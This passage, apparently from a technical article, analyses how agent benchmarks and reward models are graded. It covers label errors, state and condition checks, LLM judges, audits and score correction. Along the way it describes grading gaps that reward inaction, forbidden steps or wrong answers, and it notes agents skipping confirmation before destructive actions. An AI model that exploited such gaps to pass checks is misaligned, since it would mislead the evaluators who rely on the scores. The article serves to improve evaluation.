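If the grader's error rates are the same for both agents, A's true lead is larger than its measured lead. In the example of 1,000 web runs, the false-negative rate is 44 percent and the false-positive rate 4.6 percent, so Youden's J is about 0.51, and a two-point lead on the leaderboard would correspond to a true lead of about four. But the audits give little reason to expect equal error rates. With Tool-Veritas, the number of wrong verdicts per model ranged from zero to six in 70. On the 100 BIRD questions,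 the corrections turned 26 failures into passes for CHESS but only seven for another system, DTS-SQL.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that 37 percent of the labels in BIRD's revised development set are wrong, and conclude that leads below 5.09 points are indistinguishable from noise. By that threshold, the benchmark can't show whether the top system is better than any of the next 20.

The threshold is too high in one respect, because it is calculated as if every correction helped one system and hurt the other, when many would affect both alike. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is an upper bound on the noise. But the calculation also treats the corrections as favouring neither system on average, so the threshold can be far too low when they do favour one. Contextual-SQL, for example, led CHESS by 11 points on the original questions and trailed by 10 on the corrected ones.

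BIRD's official ranking uses a separate test set with hidden labels, which might have fewer errors. Zhou and colleagues doubt it, because they would expect the order of the leading systems to differ more between the two sets if one had many errors and the other had none. They suggest that systems get credit for the same mistakes on both sets. Their noise estimate could also be too high, in which case we could not infer anything about the hidden labels from the similar order.

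## Does running the action or checking the final state grade it better?

BIRD has these errors even though it grades queries by what they return rather than how they are worded. Many agent benchmarks also grade the result of an action rather than how the agent wrote it. This prevents many of the wrong rejections that strict matching causes. But a wrong gold label still produces a wrong expected result, and each way of checking results has its own weaknesses.

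### Comparing what two calls return

The simplest method is to run the agent's call and the gold call and compare the results. In the dice problem, the call that counts the 15 rolls that are not sixes returns the same 0.13 percent as the gold call, apart from rounding, so it passes without the annotator having to list its argument values. Running the call can also settle whether "NYC" is an acceptable city name. The agent gets the right temperature and passes if the weather service recognises the name, and deserves to fail if it doesn't.

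Two different calls can also return the same value by chance. Suppose a user asks how likely a fair coin is to land heads exactly five times in 20 tosses, and the agent calculates the probability of exactly 15 heads. The two probabilities are equal, so the agent passes although it misread the request. Similarly, a database query for orders over $100 returns the same rows as a query for orders of at least $100 unless some order costs exactly $100. Running both queries on a second database with different contents would expose many of these errors, but it requires building that database.

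Returned values are less useful for grading actions that change something. A tool that sends messages may return "sent" no matter what the message says, so the grader has to check what the action changed.

### Replaying the gold actions on a second database

τ-bench, which replays the gold actions on a second database, scores an attempt as the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output.

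The first is 1 if the two databases are identical at the end. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text the annotator required. In an example from Sierra's paper on the benchmark, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and include "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages.

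Under a final-state check, the agent can make any lookups and word its messages freely. It can also state default values explicitly, make independent changes in a different order, or use one call in place of several. A different tool passes only if it writes exactly the same data. For example, if `cancel_order` also records a reason and `update_order` does not, the databases differ.

Sierra describes this design as accepting slow, careful annotation in exchange for fast grading. A program can compare two databases instantly, but the annotators must ensure that each task has only one permissible outcome. They tested each draft with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and rewrote the customer's instructions until they saw no more ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates. Even so, many wrong gold actions and vague requests remained.

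Some tasks have several good outcomes even when the request is clear. Cuadron and colleagues accept either no checked bags or three free ones for one airline booking, and a total of 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags for another with three passengers. Lists of accepted end states soon become long. If the customer making the three-passenger booking would also accept either of two flights, the list would grow from four entries to eight.

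The required text can cause grading errors even when the database is right. The agent that correctly told the flight customer $708 failed only because its final message did not contain the string "1628". Vaghasiya and colleagues list this as a retail task, but it almost certainly belongs to the airline domain, since the retail database has no reservations.

String search is also a crude way to check a number. A search for "1628" would miss "$1,628" unless the grader removed the comma first. A search for "54.04" would match "$154.04", so an agent that overstated Mei Davis's saving by $100 would still pass that check.

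### Passing by doing nothing

If the gold actions change nothing, an agent that does nothing passes the database check. Vaghasiya and colleagues give the example of Task 10 in τ²-bench, where a customer asks to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. It passed because the database was unchanged, as expected, and no other criterion required a return.

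The paper treats the agent's pass as a weakness of grading by final state, but the agent would have failed if the gold actions had included the two returns, because the gold database would then have changed. Either the annotator left the returns out by mistake and the label is wrong, or there was a reason not to make them and the agent may have been right not to act. Comparing final states can't distinguish a justified refusal from an agent that gave up. The grader would also have to check what the agent told the customer or why it made the transfer.

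An agent can also reach the right end state in the wrong way, and Sierra acknowledges that a full score may be "necessary but not sufficient". For example, the policy requires the agent to ask the customer to confirm before it processes a return, but the database would be the same if the agent never asked.

### Comparing the state after every turn

BFCL's multi-turn tasks are checked more often, once per turn. They consist of 200 scripted conversations, each in four versions, in which the agent uses simulated services such as a file system or a trading account. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes the checker based on its code. After the conversation, the checker runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another, and compares them turn by turn. A turn passes if the two copies have identical public attributes and every result returned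 by the reference calls is among the results the agent has obtained so far.

The second condition covers lookups, which change nothing. *BFCL-v3*, the documentation for running the benchmark with the EvalScope toolkit, describes the state check as suited to writing and deleting, and the check on results as suited to reading. With both checks, an agent can't pass a weather question by doing nothing, as it could if the grader compared only states. But it can fail for skipping a lookup it didn't need. Suppose the reference lists a folder's contents before moving a file that the user has already named. An agent that moves the file without listing the folder fails, even though it reaches the right end state.

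Checking after every turn also makes timing matter. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that an agent can fail for finishing some work a turn earlier than the script expects or for writing a value in a different notation.

The state comparison covers whole objects, including details the user didn't care about. Of 50 conversations that Vaghasiya and colleagues inspected, the checker marked 25 as failures, 20 of them because the states didn't match. Some of these mismatches were real mistakes, such as a missing action, while others were differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how many were of each kind. Free text is an obvious source of trouble, because a message the agent sends becomes part of the simulated state. Comparing states therefore includes comparing the message's wording, which is the same problem AST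 matching had.

### Extra actions and unanswered questions

BFCL's multi-turn checker does not penalise extra lookups, but an extra call that changes the state can fail a turn the model had already solved. Agarwal and colleagues used the same test in a setup that required a tool call in every response, so nearly every model kept making calls, risking such a failure, until it reached the limit of 21. GPT-5.3-chat, for example, repeatedly used the `echo` command to report its answer.

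Other unnecessary actions leave the final state unchanged. An agent that deletes a file and then recreates it ends up with the same file system as one that left it alone. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed the logged runs of 13 models to look for such actions. They classified 24 of the 128 functions as destructive, meaning their effects reach other people or are hard to undo. They withdrew credit from any conversation with a destructive call beyond those in the reference, or with certain repeated changes. On the basic version of the conversations, the leading model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, dropped from 77.0 to 62.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 dropped only from 71.5 to 69.0 percent and took the lead.

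Not every call they penalised was harmful. Their rule compares the number of calls to each function with the number in the reference, so it brings back some of the problems of matching. If the reference moves a file and the agent copies it and deletes the original, the result is the same, but the deletion counts as unrequested. The list of destructive functions is also broad, since it includes any function that at least one of four annotators (two people and two language models) considered destructive, such as pressing a car's brake pedal.

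A bigger problem is that the simulated user follows a script and never answers questions. In the basic version, 322 of the 734 reference turns contain a destructive call, and none of the references includes a request for confirmation first. If an agent asks whether it should delete the file, it gets no reply and fails the turn. Asking for confirmation, which τ-bench requires, therefore makes the agent fail the task in BFCL.

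Two of the four versions are supposed to test whether an agent asks when something is missing. For example, the user may want to buy shares without saying in which company. The reference contains no call for that turn, and the checker skips it. Liu and Han found that asking therefore earns no credit on that turn, while a guess affects the grade only if it changes the state in later turns.

To measure the decision itself, they compared 223 of these incomplete requests with their complete versions. GPT-5.4 attempted the state-changing action on 83.4 percent of the complete requests and held back on 78.0 percent of the incomplete ones. The average of the two, 80.7 percent, was the highest of seven models, but BFCL's official score on the incomplete items ranked it sixth. Adding a line that told GPT-5.4 to act without asking raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category.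 Its decisions were no better, with an average change of 1.1 points and a confidence interval that included zero.

Kovalenko and Redchych tried the opposite remedy, a scripted user who answers questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average, mostly from conversations in which it received an answer. None of the seven open models tested this way showed a clear gain. Three rarely asked questions, and others asked but did not reliably act on the reply.

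### Checking only named conditions

A grader can also test a few conditions instead of comparing the whole end state with a gold one. For a flight booking, it might check that the customer has a seat on the right flight and has paid for no bags. Any number of free bags would then pass, and the grader would ignore fields that have nothing to do with the request. Someone still has to write the conditions, and a wrong condition is as harmful as a wrong gold label.

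This method can miss side effects. An agent that books the right flight and also cancels the customer's hotel meets both conditions. Comparing whole databases would catch the cancelled hotel even if no one had anticipated it, but would also fail an agent for a harmless difference. A good compromise is to name the required changes and the fields that may vary, and require everything else to stay the same. AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated applications, does something similar. Kovalenko and Redchych note that its tests of the final database also check for unintended changes.

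### What if the tools don't do what they advertise?

All these methods rely on the benchmark's own tools working properly. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks against the tools' descriptions and other documentation. They confirmed seven defects and reported findings to three of the four development teams in September 2026.

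| Benchmark | Action | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Write to a patient's record | Reports success but writes nothing |
| τ²-bench | Add mobile data to a phone line | Works on suspended lines, though the line must be active |
| τ²-bench | Cancel a flight reservation | Doesn't release the seats |
| AgentDojo | Update a scheduled payment | Can't switch off "recurring" but reports an update |
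| AgentDojo | Reserve a rental car | Doesn't store the end time |
| AgentDojo | Invite someone to Slack | Doesn't send the promised email |
| MM-ToolSandbox | List items from the payment app Venmo | Ignores the requested sort order |

Finding defects in seven of the 34 tools doesn't show how common such defects are, because the researchers already knew of some of them and chose some of the other tools by hand. They give a rate only for AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions. They extended the audit to all 25 of its state-changing tools and found that at least five didn't match their descriptions. The true number may be higher, because their automated checker missed most of the faults they planted to test it.

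A defective tool doesn't necessarily cause a wrong verdict, because the grader replays the gold actions with the same tool the agent used. If cancelling a flight fails to release the seats, the error appears in both the agent's database and the grader's, so the two still match. Bellibatlu and colleagues replayed ten gold trajectories for the two τ²-bench defects, and none triggered either defect.

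The researchers then built cases to test the effect of a missing check in the tool that adds mobile data. The tool's description requires an active line, but the tool didn't enforce this. The τ²-bench telecom tasks test named conditions, and 1,120 of them have gold actions that add mobile data. The researchers altered each of these so that the agent suspended the customer's line, added the data, and then reactivated the line. All 1,120 altered attempts passed. After the researchers restored the check, the tool refused to add the data and all 1,120 attempts failed. Agents may rarely or never suspend a line first in normal use, but the experiment shows that a grader whose conditions cover only the result can give full marks to an attempt that includes a forbidden step.

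MedAgentBench has a more fundamental problem. It simulates an electronic health record in which an agent can look up patients and, supposedly, place orders or record measurements. When the agent submits a change, the program checks that the request has a valid format and replies that it "executed successfully", but doesn't change any record. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but the agent's instructions do not.

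The grader then looks for that success message in the transcript and checks the contents of the request. Of the 300 tasks, 150 involve a change, but the grader never reads the record afterwards to see whether it changed. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0 to 71.33 percent for 12 models, therefore measure whether the agent wrote the right request. That is a useful skill to test, but the method is closer to reference matching than to state-based grading. It could also be unfair to careful agents, because an agent that reads the record back to confirm its change will not find it, and may submit the request again or report a failure.

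### How much does a language-model judge vary?

A language-model judge needs no gold end state and can accept outcomes that nobody anticipated, but its verdicts can change from one run to the next. For each task, LiveMCPBench uses a language model to list the key points the agent should achieve, then uses it again to judge whether the agent's trajectory and answer achieve them. Since the model writes a new list each time, the criteria can change even if the agent does exactly the same thing. People have written out the steps for each task, but the grader uses them only if the model fails to produce a list.

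Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the full 95-task benchmark 23 times with the same settings. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a mean of 69.4 percent and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If two equally good agents varied this much and were each tested once, their scores would differ by more than 7.6 points about a third of the time.

The agent also started afresh in each run, so these figures combine its variation with the judge's. Measuring the judge alone would require grading the same trajectories repeatedly, which the researchers did not do. The size of the variation is surprising, though. If every task had the same 69.4 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be

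√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 0.047,

or 4.7 points. It would be smaller if, as one would expect, the agent nearly always passed some tasks and nearly always failed others. The observed 5.4 points is a rough estimate from 23 runs, but it suggests that something affected many tasks in the same run. An online tool that was temporarily unavailable could have done this, in which case neither the agent nor the judge would be to blame.

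A fixed list of criteria and a stronger judge would probably help. The default judge was GPT-4.1-mini, which is weaker than the one LiveMCPBench recommends.

### Combining state checks with a judge

Tool-Veritas, Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, uses both methods. After each turn, a program checks named conditions, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains a new event. All required conditions must hold. A language model then judges only what the program can't check, such as whether the agent explained its actions properly, and it can't overrule a failed condition. If a tool call fails, the agent has a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark records successful corrections separately.

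Experts agreed with 95.5 percent of its verdicts on 420 runs, and the 19 wrong ones were all false negatives. The absence of false positives is encouraging, but only the 55 runs that the experts judged to be failures could have produced one. If the true false-positive rate were 5 percent, the chance of seeing none in 55 runs would still be about 6 percent.

The agreement rate also looks better than it is because most runs succeeded. The experts passed 365 of the 420, so a grader that passed every run would have agreed with them 87 percent of the time, more than the 80 percent agreement the audit found for BFCL. Vaghasiya and colleagues present the result as support for the design, not as a controlled comparison.

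The result also provides little evidence about the language-model judge. The conditions passed 348 runs and the complete grader passed 346, so the judge changed only two verdicts, and at least 17 of the 19 wrong rejections must have come from the conditions. Well-written conditions seem to have worked well on these tasks, though they wrongly rejected about 5 percent of successful runs.

### Choosing a grader

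For tasks that change something, it is usually best to check named conditions and look for unwanted changes. If the task is only to find information, the grader should compare returned values or the final answer. If it matters how the agent acts, for instance because it must ask before deleting a file, the grader also has to examine the trajectory.

Once a simulator exists, grading a run by its state costs little, and Kovalenko and Redchych could regrade old runs without using the models again. Running the agents is the larger expense. Running Claude Haiku 5.5 on all 800 of BFCL's multi-turn conversations took 8,696 requests and cost $2.75, and Kovalenko and Redchych estimate that the same run would cost $193 with Claude Fable 5.1. Repeated runs multiply that cost, and a benchmark would need to average about 29 runs per agent to reduce a standard deviation of 5.4 points to one point.

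| Grader | Equivalent actions it accepts | What it gets wrong | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST matching | Different formatting, and any values the annotator listed | Rejects unlisted values, other tools and extra calls | A tool description and a gold call for each task |
| Comparing returned values | Any call that returns the same result | Passes coincidences; of little use for actions that return only a confirmation | Working tools, and stable data or a tolerance |
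| Comparing final databases | Any route to the same end state | Rejects other valid end states; can pass inaction and ignores how the agent acted | A simulator, and tasks with only one permissible outcome |
| Comparing state and results after each turn | Extra lookups, and other routes within a turn | Rejects early work and skipped lookups; misses changes that the agent undoes | A simulator and reference calls for every turn |
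| Checking named conditions | Any end state that meets them | Misses side effects and forbidden steps that no condition covers | A simulator and conditions written for each task |
| Language-model judge | Potentially any valid outcome | Verdicts and criteria can vary between runs | Model calls for every attempt, and repeated runs |
| Conditions plus a judge | Any end state that meets the conditions, if the judge also approves | Rejects good outcomes when a condition is too strict | A simulator, written conditions and some model calls |

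## How can wrong labels be found and scores corrected?

Even a well-chosen grader gives wrong verdicts when its labels or conditions are wrong, so both need checking. An auditor needs a random sample of runs to estimate how often a benchmark is wrong. Starting with the tasks that look suspicious is better for fixing as many faults as possible, but the number of faults found there doesn't show how common faults are elsewhere.

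### The steps of an audit

A sample for estimating error rates should include passes as well as failures, and runs by more than one agent. Dong and colleagues grouped recorded failures by agent for the web benchmarks and by application for OSWorld, then picked from the groups in turn so that no group would dominate. They tested their labelling instructions on eight extra runs, which they left out of the results.

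Reviewers should judge the runs without seeing the official verdicts, since knowing that a run failed may lead them to look for a reason for the failure. Dong and colleagues could not hide the verdicts because every run in their sample was a recorded failure. Including runs recorded as passes in the sample solves this problem.

The reviewer compares the trajectory with the user's request, not with the gold label, and needs the whole record. When Dong and colleagues withheld screenshots from their two model reviewers, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. Human review is slow, taking 36 hours for 200 runs at the 10.8 minutes per run that Vaghasiya and colleagues reported.

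The auditor then has to identify the cause of each wrong verdict, because the cause determines how to repair the task and rescore it. If only the label or the grading rule has changed, a program can regrade the stored runs. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, withheld 21 of 380 questions after an audit of its multiple-choice questions and recalculated every result from the models' original answers. If the instructions or the environment have changed, the agents must try the task again. The new score may then partly reflect an easier task, as may have happened with the corrected τ-bench.

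Finally, the auditor should publish the old and new scores together, with the versions of the tasks, labels and grader used for each. Vaghasiya and colleagues built Harness Lab, software that records these versions and stores the reviewers' verdicts separately from the official ones. Jin and colleagues released two corrected versions of BIRD's Mini-Dev set. One repairs only the gold queries, and the other also resolves ambiguities in the questions, so anyone who prefers the original questions can use the first.

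### Finding suspects from the scores

The easiest way to find labels that may be wrong is to look at existing scores. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. But this check misses faulty tasks that agents sometimes pass, as well as every false positive. It can also bias the corrected scores. AndroidControl-Curated used a similar filter, so its corrections could raise but not lower the scores of the three agents used as the filter.

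After 21 models had answered every question in *BioEVAL*, experts reviewed the 20 that the fewest models got right and the 20 that every model got right. They decided that 2 of the 40 should be removed and 19 needed revision. Questions that every model passes are worth reviewing because the models may all have made the same mistake as the annotator. The experts did not review the other 340 questions this way.

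Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the pattern of scores across a benchmark to flag questions that may be faulty. They assume that the benchmark measures one underlying ability, summarized by a model's average score, so results on each question should fall within a predictable range. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak models pass, something is probably wrong with it. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed problems in up to 84 percent of the flagged questions. The assumption of a single ability may fit agent benchmarks less well, since a valid task could depend on an unusual skill, such as reading a long refund policy.

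### Having a model read the labels

A model can also check the labels without waiting for an agent to fail. This is simplest when a label is just the next call, as in *CONFETTI* (2025). For each of the 506 turns, Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-5 the conversation so far, the available functions and the current label. When GPT-5 flagged a label as wrong, it suggested a correction, which a person accepted, rejected or replaced by hand. A second round mainly checked the entries edited by hand.

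No person checked the labels that GPT-5 approved, so the method can't measure how many errors GPT-5 missed. Having people check a random sample of the approved labels would give an estimate. Dong and colleagues took this precaution with their own two model reviewers by having people label 30 of the 76 runs on which the models agreed.

Longer tasks are harder to check because the fault often lies in a contradiction between two files. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built BenchGuard to check tasks that agents solve by writing and running code. It gives a model the task's instruction, gold program, grading script and environment settings in one prompt and has it look for conflicts between them. For each fault, the model must cite the relevant lines and rate the fault's seriousness and its own confidence.

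BenchGuard was first run on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to validate. It found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. In one task, the instruction names one heart-recording file, but the gold program reads another. Another task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grading script looks for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails.

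The researchers found these faults with BenchGuard, so the faults can't be used to measure how many others it missed. BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test because independent experts had already revised 17 of the 50 tasks in one subset. Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 separate faults. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 13 of them exactly, and five models together identified 20. Auditing all 50 tasks with all five models cost $14.38.

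*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool that explores the benchmark's files itself. Using the same Claude model, it identified 15 of the 24 BixBench faults. On Terminal-Bench 2, where it could also read recorded runs, it identified 14 of the 21 faults for which the maintainers had separately proposed fixes. Wang and colleagues then ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged 25.7 percent for a major fault. People have not confirmed most of these findings, so this figure is not an error rate. On BixBench, only half of the tool's findings exactly matched a fault on the experts' list, though the list may be incomplete.

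SAR-Agent, the o3-based reviewer that Jin and colleagues used on BIRD, checks gold queries by running its own queries on the database. Each query tests one aspect of the gold query, and the result guides the next check. It could, for example, count rows before and after two tables are joined to see whether the gold query counts the same record several times. SAR-Agent took about five steps and cost $0.44 per example. It caught 138 of the 161 faulty examples that Arcwise's experts had found by hand. This was an easier test than BenchGuard's, since SAR-Agent got credit for any valid objection to an example, even if the experts had objected to something else.

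The best time to find a wrong label is before release. *A Matter of TASTE* describes a check for newly generated customer service tasks. An agent receives the gold calls in scrambled order with some arguments hidden, and must reach the gold end state by talking to the simulated user. If it can't, the task is discarded or generated again. Passing shows that the gold end state is reachable, but not that it matches the user's request, because the hints lead the agent towards the gold answer even when that answer is wrong.

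### False alarms and imposed mistakes

BenchGuard's five models produced 383 findings on the 50 BixBench tasks. Of these, 272 matched none of the experts' revisions, even loosely. Tu and colleagues sorted them as follows.

| Kind of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about the grading, with no sign that it affects a score | 112 |
| Dispute over a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information the environment already provides | 44 |
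| Reasonable clarification that wouldn't affect grading | 44 |
| Probable fault | 24 |

The 24 probable faults involved only five tasks, because several models had reported the same faults. A person had to read and discard another 248 findings, about 65 percent of the total. The sorting took less than an hour, or at most 13 seconds per finding on average. Most findings may have been easy to dismiss, but a reviewer working that fast could also dismiss a real fault.

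False alarms do more harm if someone acts on them. In one of the five tasks, the gold program leaves out two biological samples, and the instruction doesn't mention the exclusion. All five models flagged it. The program's author may have had a good reason to exclude the samples. If so, the instruction should mention the exclusion, and putting the samples back would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve every repair.

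A person's approval is a weaker safeguard when they see the model's answer first. The CONFETTI reviewer started from GPT-5's suggestions, and six of the eight models that Agarwal and colleagues later compared were GPT-5 models. Labels biased towards the way GPT-5 tends to answer would have favoured those six models. The results show no clear sign of this, since Qwen-3.5-9B got the most turns right in the 52-turn test sample.

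The risk is greater if the model alone can decide whether a label is correct. When Jin and colleagues corrected their 100 BIRD examples, they revised each one up to three times to reach agreement with SAR-Agent. For new benchmarks, they propose accepting a label without further human review if SAR-Agent finds nothing wrong. If SAR-Agent caught faulty labels at the same rate as it did on Arcwise's list, about one in seven would be accepted.

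A reviewer who reads the labels can find some false positives that a review of only an agent's failures would miss. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The gold query sorted lap times as text, which ranks an 11-minute lap below a 2-minute one because "1" comes before "2". Nothing in the database exposed the mistake, so a system that made the same mistake could still pass. Jin and colleagues corrected the query and added a fictitious driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes. They changed the data in this way for six of the 48 examples they corrected.

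Other false positives depend on what the agent does, such as cancelling an order without asking the customer to confirm. Reading labels can't show how often these occur, so someone has to read runs that passed.

### CORE-Bench: a better agent or better grading?

In December 2025, the CORE-Bench leaderboard team announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 95 percent on the benchmark, which tests the ability to reproduce scientific papers from their code and data. The score published a week earlier was 42 percent. Better grading accounts for less than a third of the difference.

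The first 36 points came from changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. Before anyone corrected the grading, Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with the leaderboard's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78 percent with Claude Code. The effect depends on the model, and the same change lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score by almost 10 points.

The other 17 points came from fixing nine tasks. The benchmark accepted any answer within a 95 percent prediction interval based on three runs of each paper's code. If all three runs gave the same number, the interval shrank to that number, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Some other tasks were vague enough to allow a second valid reading. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and marked them correct by hand. They removed the ninth task because it needed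 a dataset that was no longer online.

Most of these faults did little harm at first, when the best agents scored around 20 percent. An agent that can't get the code to run never produces an answer with a rounding error. Opus 4.5 also often solved tasks by a correct method the creators hadn't expected. An audit of the early agents' runs would therefore have found few of these faults, so a benchmark that passed an audit two years ago may need another.

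The same fixes might have raised the 42 percent, but the announcement gives no regraded score for CORE-Agent, so the scaffold's true effect could be somewhat larger or smaller than 36 points. The announcement also doesn't describe any check of the answers that the grader had accepted, and if some of those were wrong, 95 percent is too high.

### Correcting a score without repairing the labels

An auditor who knows a grader's error rates can correct an agent's score without repairing a single label. Solving the earlier formula for the true success rate p, with a again the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate, gives

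p = (observed score − a) / (1 − a − b).

Lee and colleagues recommend this estimator for language-model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate the error rates from a calibration sample, in which reviewers judge whether each run is correct. The estimate of b is the share of runs judged correct that the grader failed, and the estimate of a is the share of runs judged incorrect that it passed.

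Suppose reviewers audit 500 random runs and judge 400 correct and 100 incorrect. The grader failed 60 of the 400 and passed 3 of the 100, so b = 0.15 and a = 0.03. If the agent scored 68.6 percent on a separate set of 1,000 tasks, the corrected score is

(0.686 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03 − 0.15) = 0.656 / 0.82 = 0.80.

This is the agent from the first example, whose true rate was 80 percent. In practice, the corrected score is less precise than the original because the error rates are also estimates. Write s for the observed score, n for the number of scored attempts, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of correct and incorrect runs in the audit. If the audited runs are independent of the scored ones, the standard error is approximately

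(1/J) × √[ s(1 − s)/n + p²b(1 − b)/m₁ + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/m₀ ],

where J = 1 − a − b. In the example this is 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the uncorrected score. With only 100 audited runs in the same proportions, it would be about 4.4 points, so the 95 percent interval would run from roughly 71 to 89 percent. An audit of 500 runs, at 10.8 minutes each, takes 90 hours.

Dividing by J also makes the correction unreliable when the grader is poor. At a J of 0.25, which is within the range Li found for judges of code patches, any error in the observed score becomes four times as large in the corrected score.

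### When only the failures have been checked

Many audits can't supply a and b because they cover only failures. A simpler calculation is possible if the reviewers sampled from the same agent's failures. Take an agent that scores 40 percent, and suppose 10.7 percent of its failures are false negatives, the rate that Dong and colleagues found. Out of 100 tasks it failed 60, and about 6.4 of those failures should have been passes. Its corrected score is

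0.40 + 0.60 × 0.107 = 0.464,

or about 46 percent.

The corrected score is between 44 and 50 percent if the false-negative share falls within its 95 percent interval of 6.7 to 16.6 percent. Excluding the 4.7 percent of failures that came from broken tasks would raise the central estimate to about 48 percent.

This correction assumes that every pass is right. An audit that covers only failures cannot find wrong passes, so it can never lower a score. In the expert review by Lù and colleagues, about 16 percent of the passes were wrong. At that rate, the agent would lose 6.5 of its 40 passes, which would cancel the correction and leave its score at 40 percent.

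The 10.7 percent is also an average over five benchmarks. At WebArena's rate of 21.7 percent, a score of 40 percent would rise to 53 percent, and at WorkArena's rate of zero it wouldn't change.

### Why one agent's error rates may not fit another

Fiedler warns that auditing one agent and applying its error rates to the whole leaderboard can bias comparisons, and that the bias grows as J shrinks.

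Suppose agents A and B both truly succeed on 80 percent of tasks, and the grader passes 3 percent of each agent's failures. The grader also wrongly fails 15 percent of A's correct attempts but only 5 percent of B's, perhaps because B formats its answers the way the annotators did. A scores 68.6 percent and B scores 76.6 percent. If an auditor corrects both scores using A's error rates, A's score becomes 80 percent, which is correct, but B's becomes 89.8 percent. The correction widens B's lead from 8 points to almost 10, even though the agents are equally good.

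Correcting every score with the same rates can't repair a wrong ranking either, because it multiplies all the gaps between scores by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. Occasionally a corrected score is impossible, which shows that the rates don't fit that agent. For example, with A's error rates, an agent that scored 90 percent would have a corrected score of 106 percent.

The alternative is to audit each agent separately. For two agents with 500 runs each, that would take 180 hours of review, and the standard error of the difference between their corrected scores would still be about 3.5 points.

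## What does a reward model learn from wrong labels?

Correcting a leaderboard does not fix models already trained on its labels. A reward model is trained to score an agent's actions. Developers use it to pick the best of several attempts, to filter training data, or to supply rewards while an agent trains. It can score calls for requests that have no gold label. But it learned what a correct call looks like from gold labels, so it can repeat their mistakes on these requests, where there is no label to check its scores against.

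### From gold calls to training pairs

Two unrelated teams published reward models for tool calls in 2025, and both named them ToolRM. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) at IBM built theirs from public datasets that already had a gold answer for every request. Eleven open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, attempted the requests, and a program compared each attempt with the gold call. It discarded exact matches and treated every other call as incorrect, keeping at most one per request. This produced 180,000 examples, including 10,000 from a dataset of requests that the agent can't fulfil. The researchers replaced function and parameter names with random strings to stop the models from repeating memorised calls.

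The reward model reads the tool descriptions, the conversation and one call, and outputs a number r. If r₊ is its score for the gold call and r₋ its score for the incorrect one, the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for preferences, gives the probability that the gold call is better:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₊ − r₋)).

Training maximizes this probability across all the pairs, which raises the scores of gold calls and lowers those of mismatched calls. It never checks whether a mismatched call would have worked.

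Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), from the University of Macau and Alibaba's Qwen team, describe the other ToolRM in *One Model to Critique Them All*. They cut recorded conversations from seven datasets at each assistant message and had five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write their own versions of that message. A response scores zero if it has the wrong number of calls or repeats one. Otherwise, a program finds the best match for each gold call among the response's calls to the same function and gives credit for the share of parameters that agree. The San Francisco weather call with the added `units="celsius"` would score 0.5, because only one of its two parameters is in the gold call.

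The researchers paired responses with different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as better. This can favour the wrong call. Suppose the gold call books a table at Luigi's with `date="2026-12-24"` and `time="19:00"`. An agent that writes `date="24 December 2026"` and `time="7 pm"` gets a third of the credit, even if the booking tool accepts those formats. An agent that books the 25th but otherwise matches the gold call gets two thirds.

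Li, Tu and colleagues also dropped every case in which none of the five models' responses fully matched the gold response, because the request or the label was probably faulty. This filter should remove many wrong labels, since a model would rarely make the same mistake as the annotator. But if even one model does, the case stays in and the correct responses become the rejected ones.

From what remained, they selected 30,000 pairs, prioritizing tasks with more calls and parameters and balancing large and small score differences. Both choices make the training data harder and probably less reliable. Each extra parameter is another chance for a harmless mismatch, and one such mismatch can account for a small score difference.

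### When wrong labels leave the order intact

Let p be the probability that a particular kind of call is correct. A reward model that learned its labels perfectly would reproduce the probability that the labels mark the call correct. By the same formula as for benchmark scores, with a again the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate, that is

learned probability = a + (1 − a − b)p.

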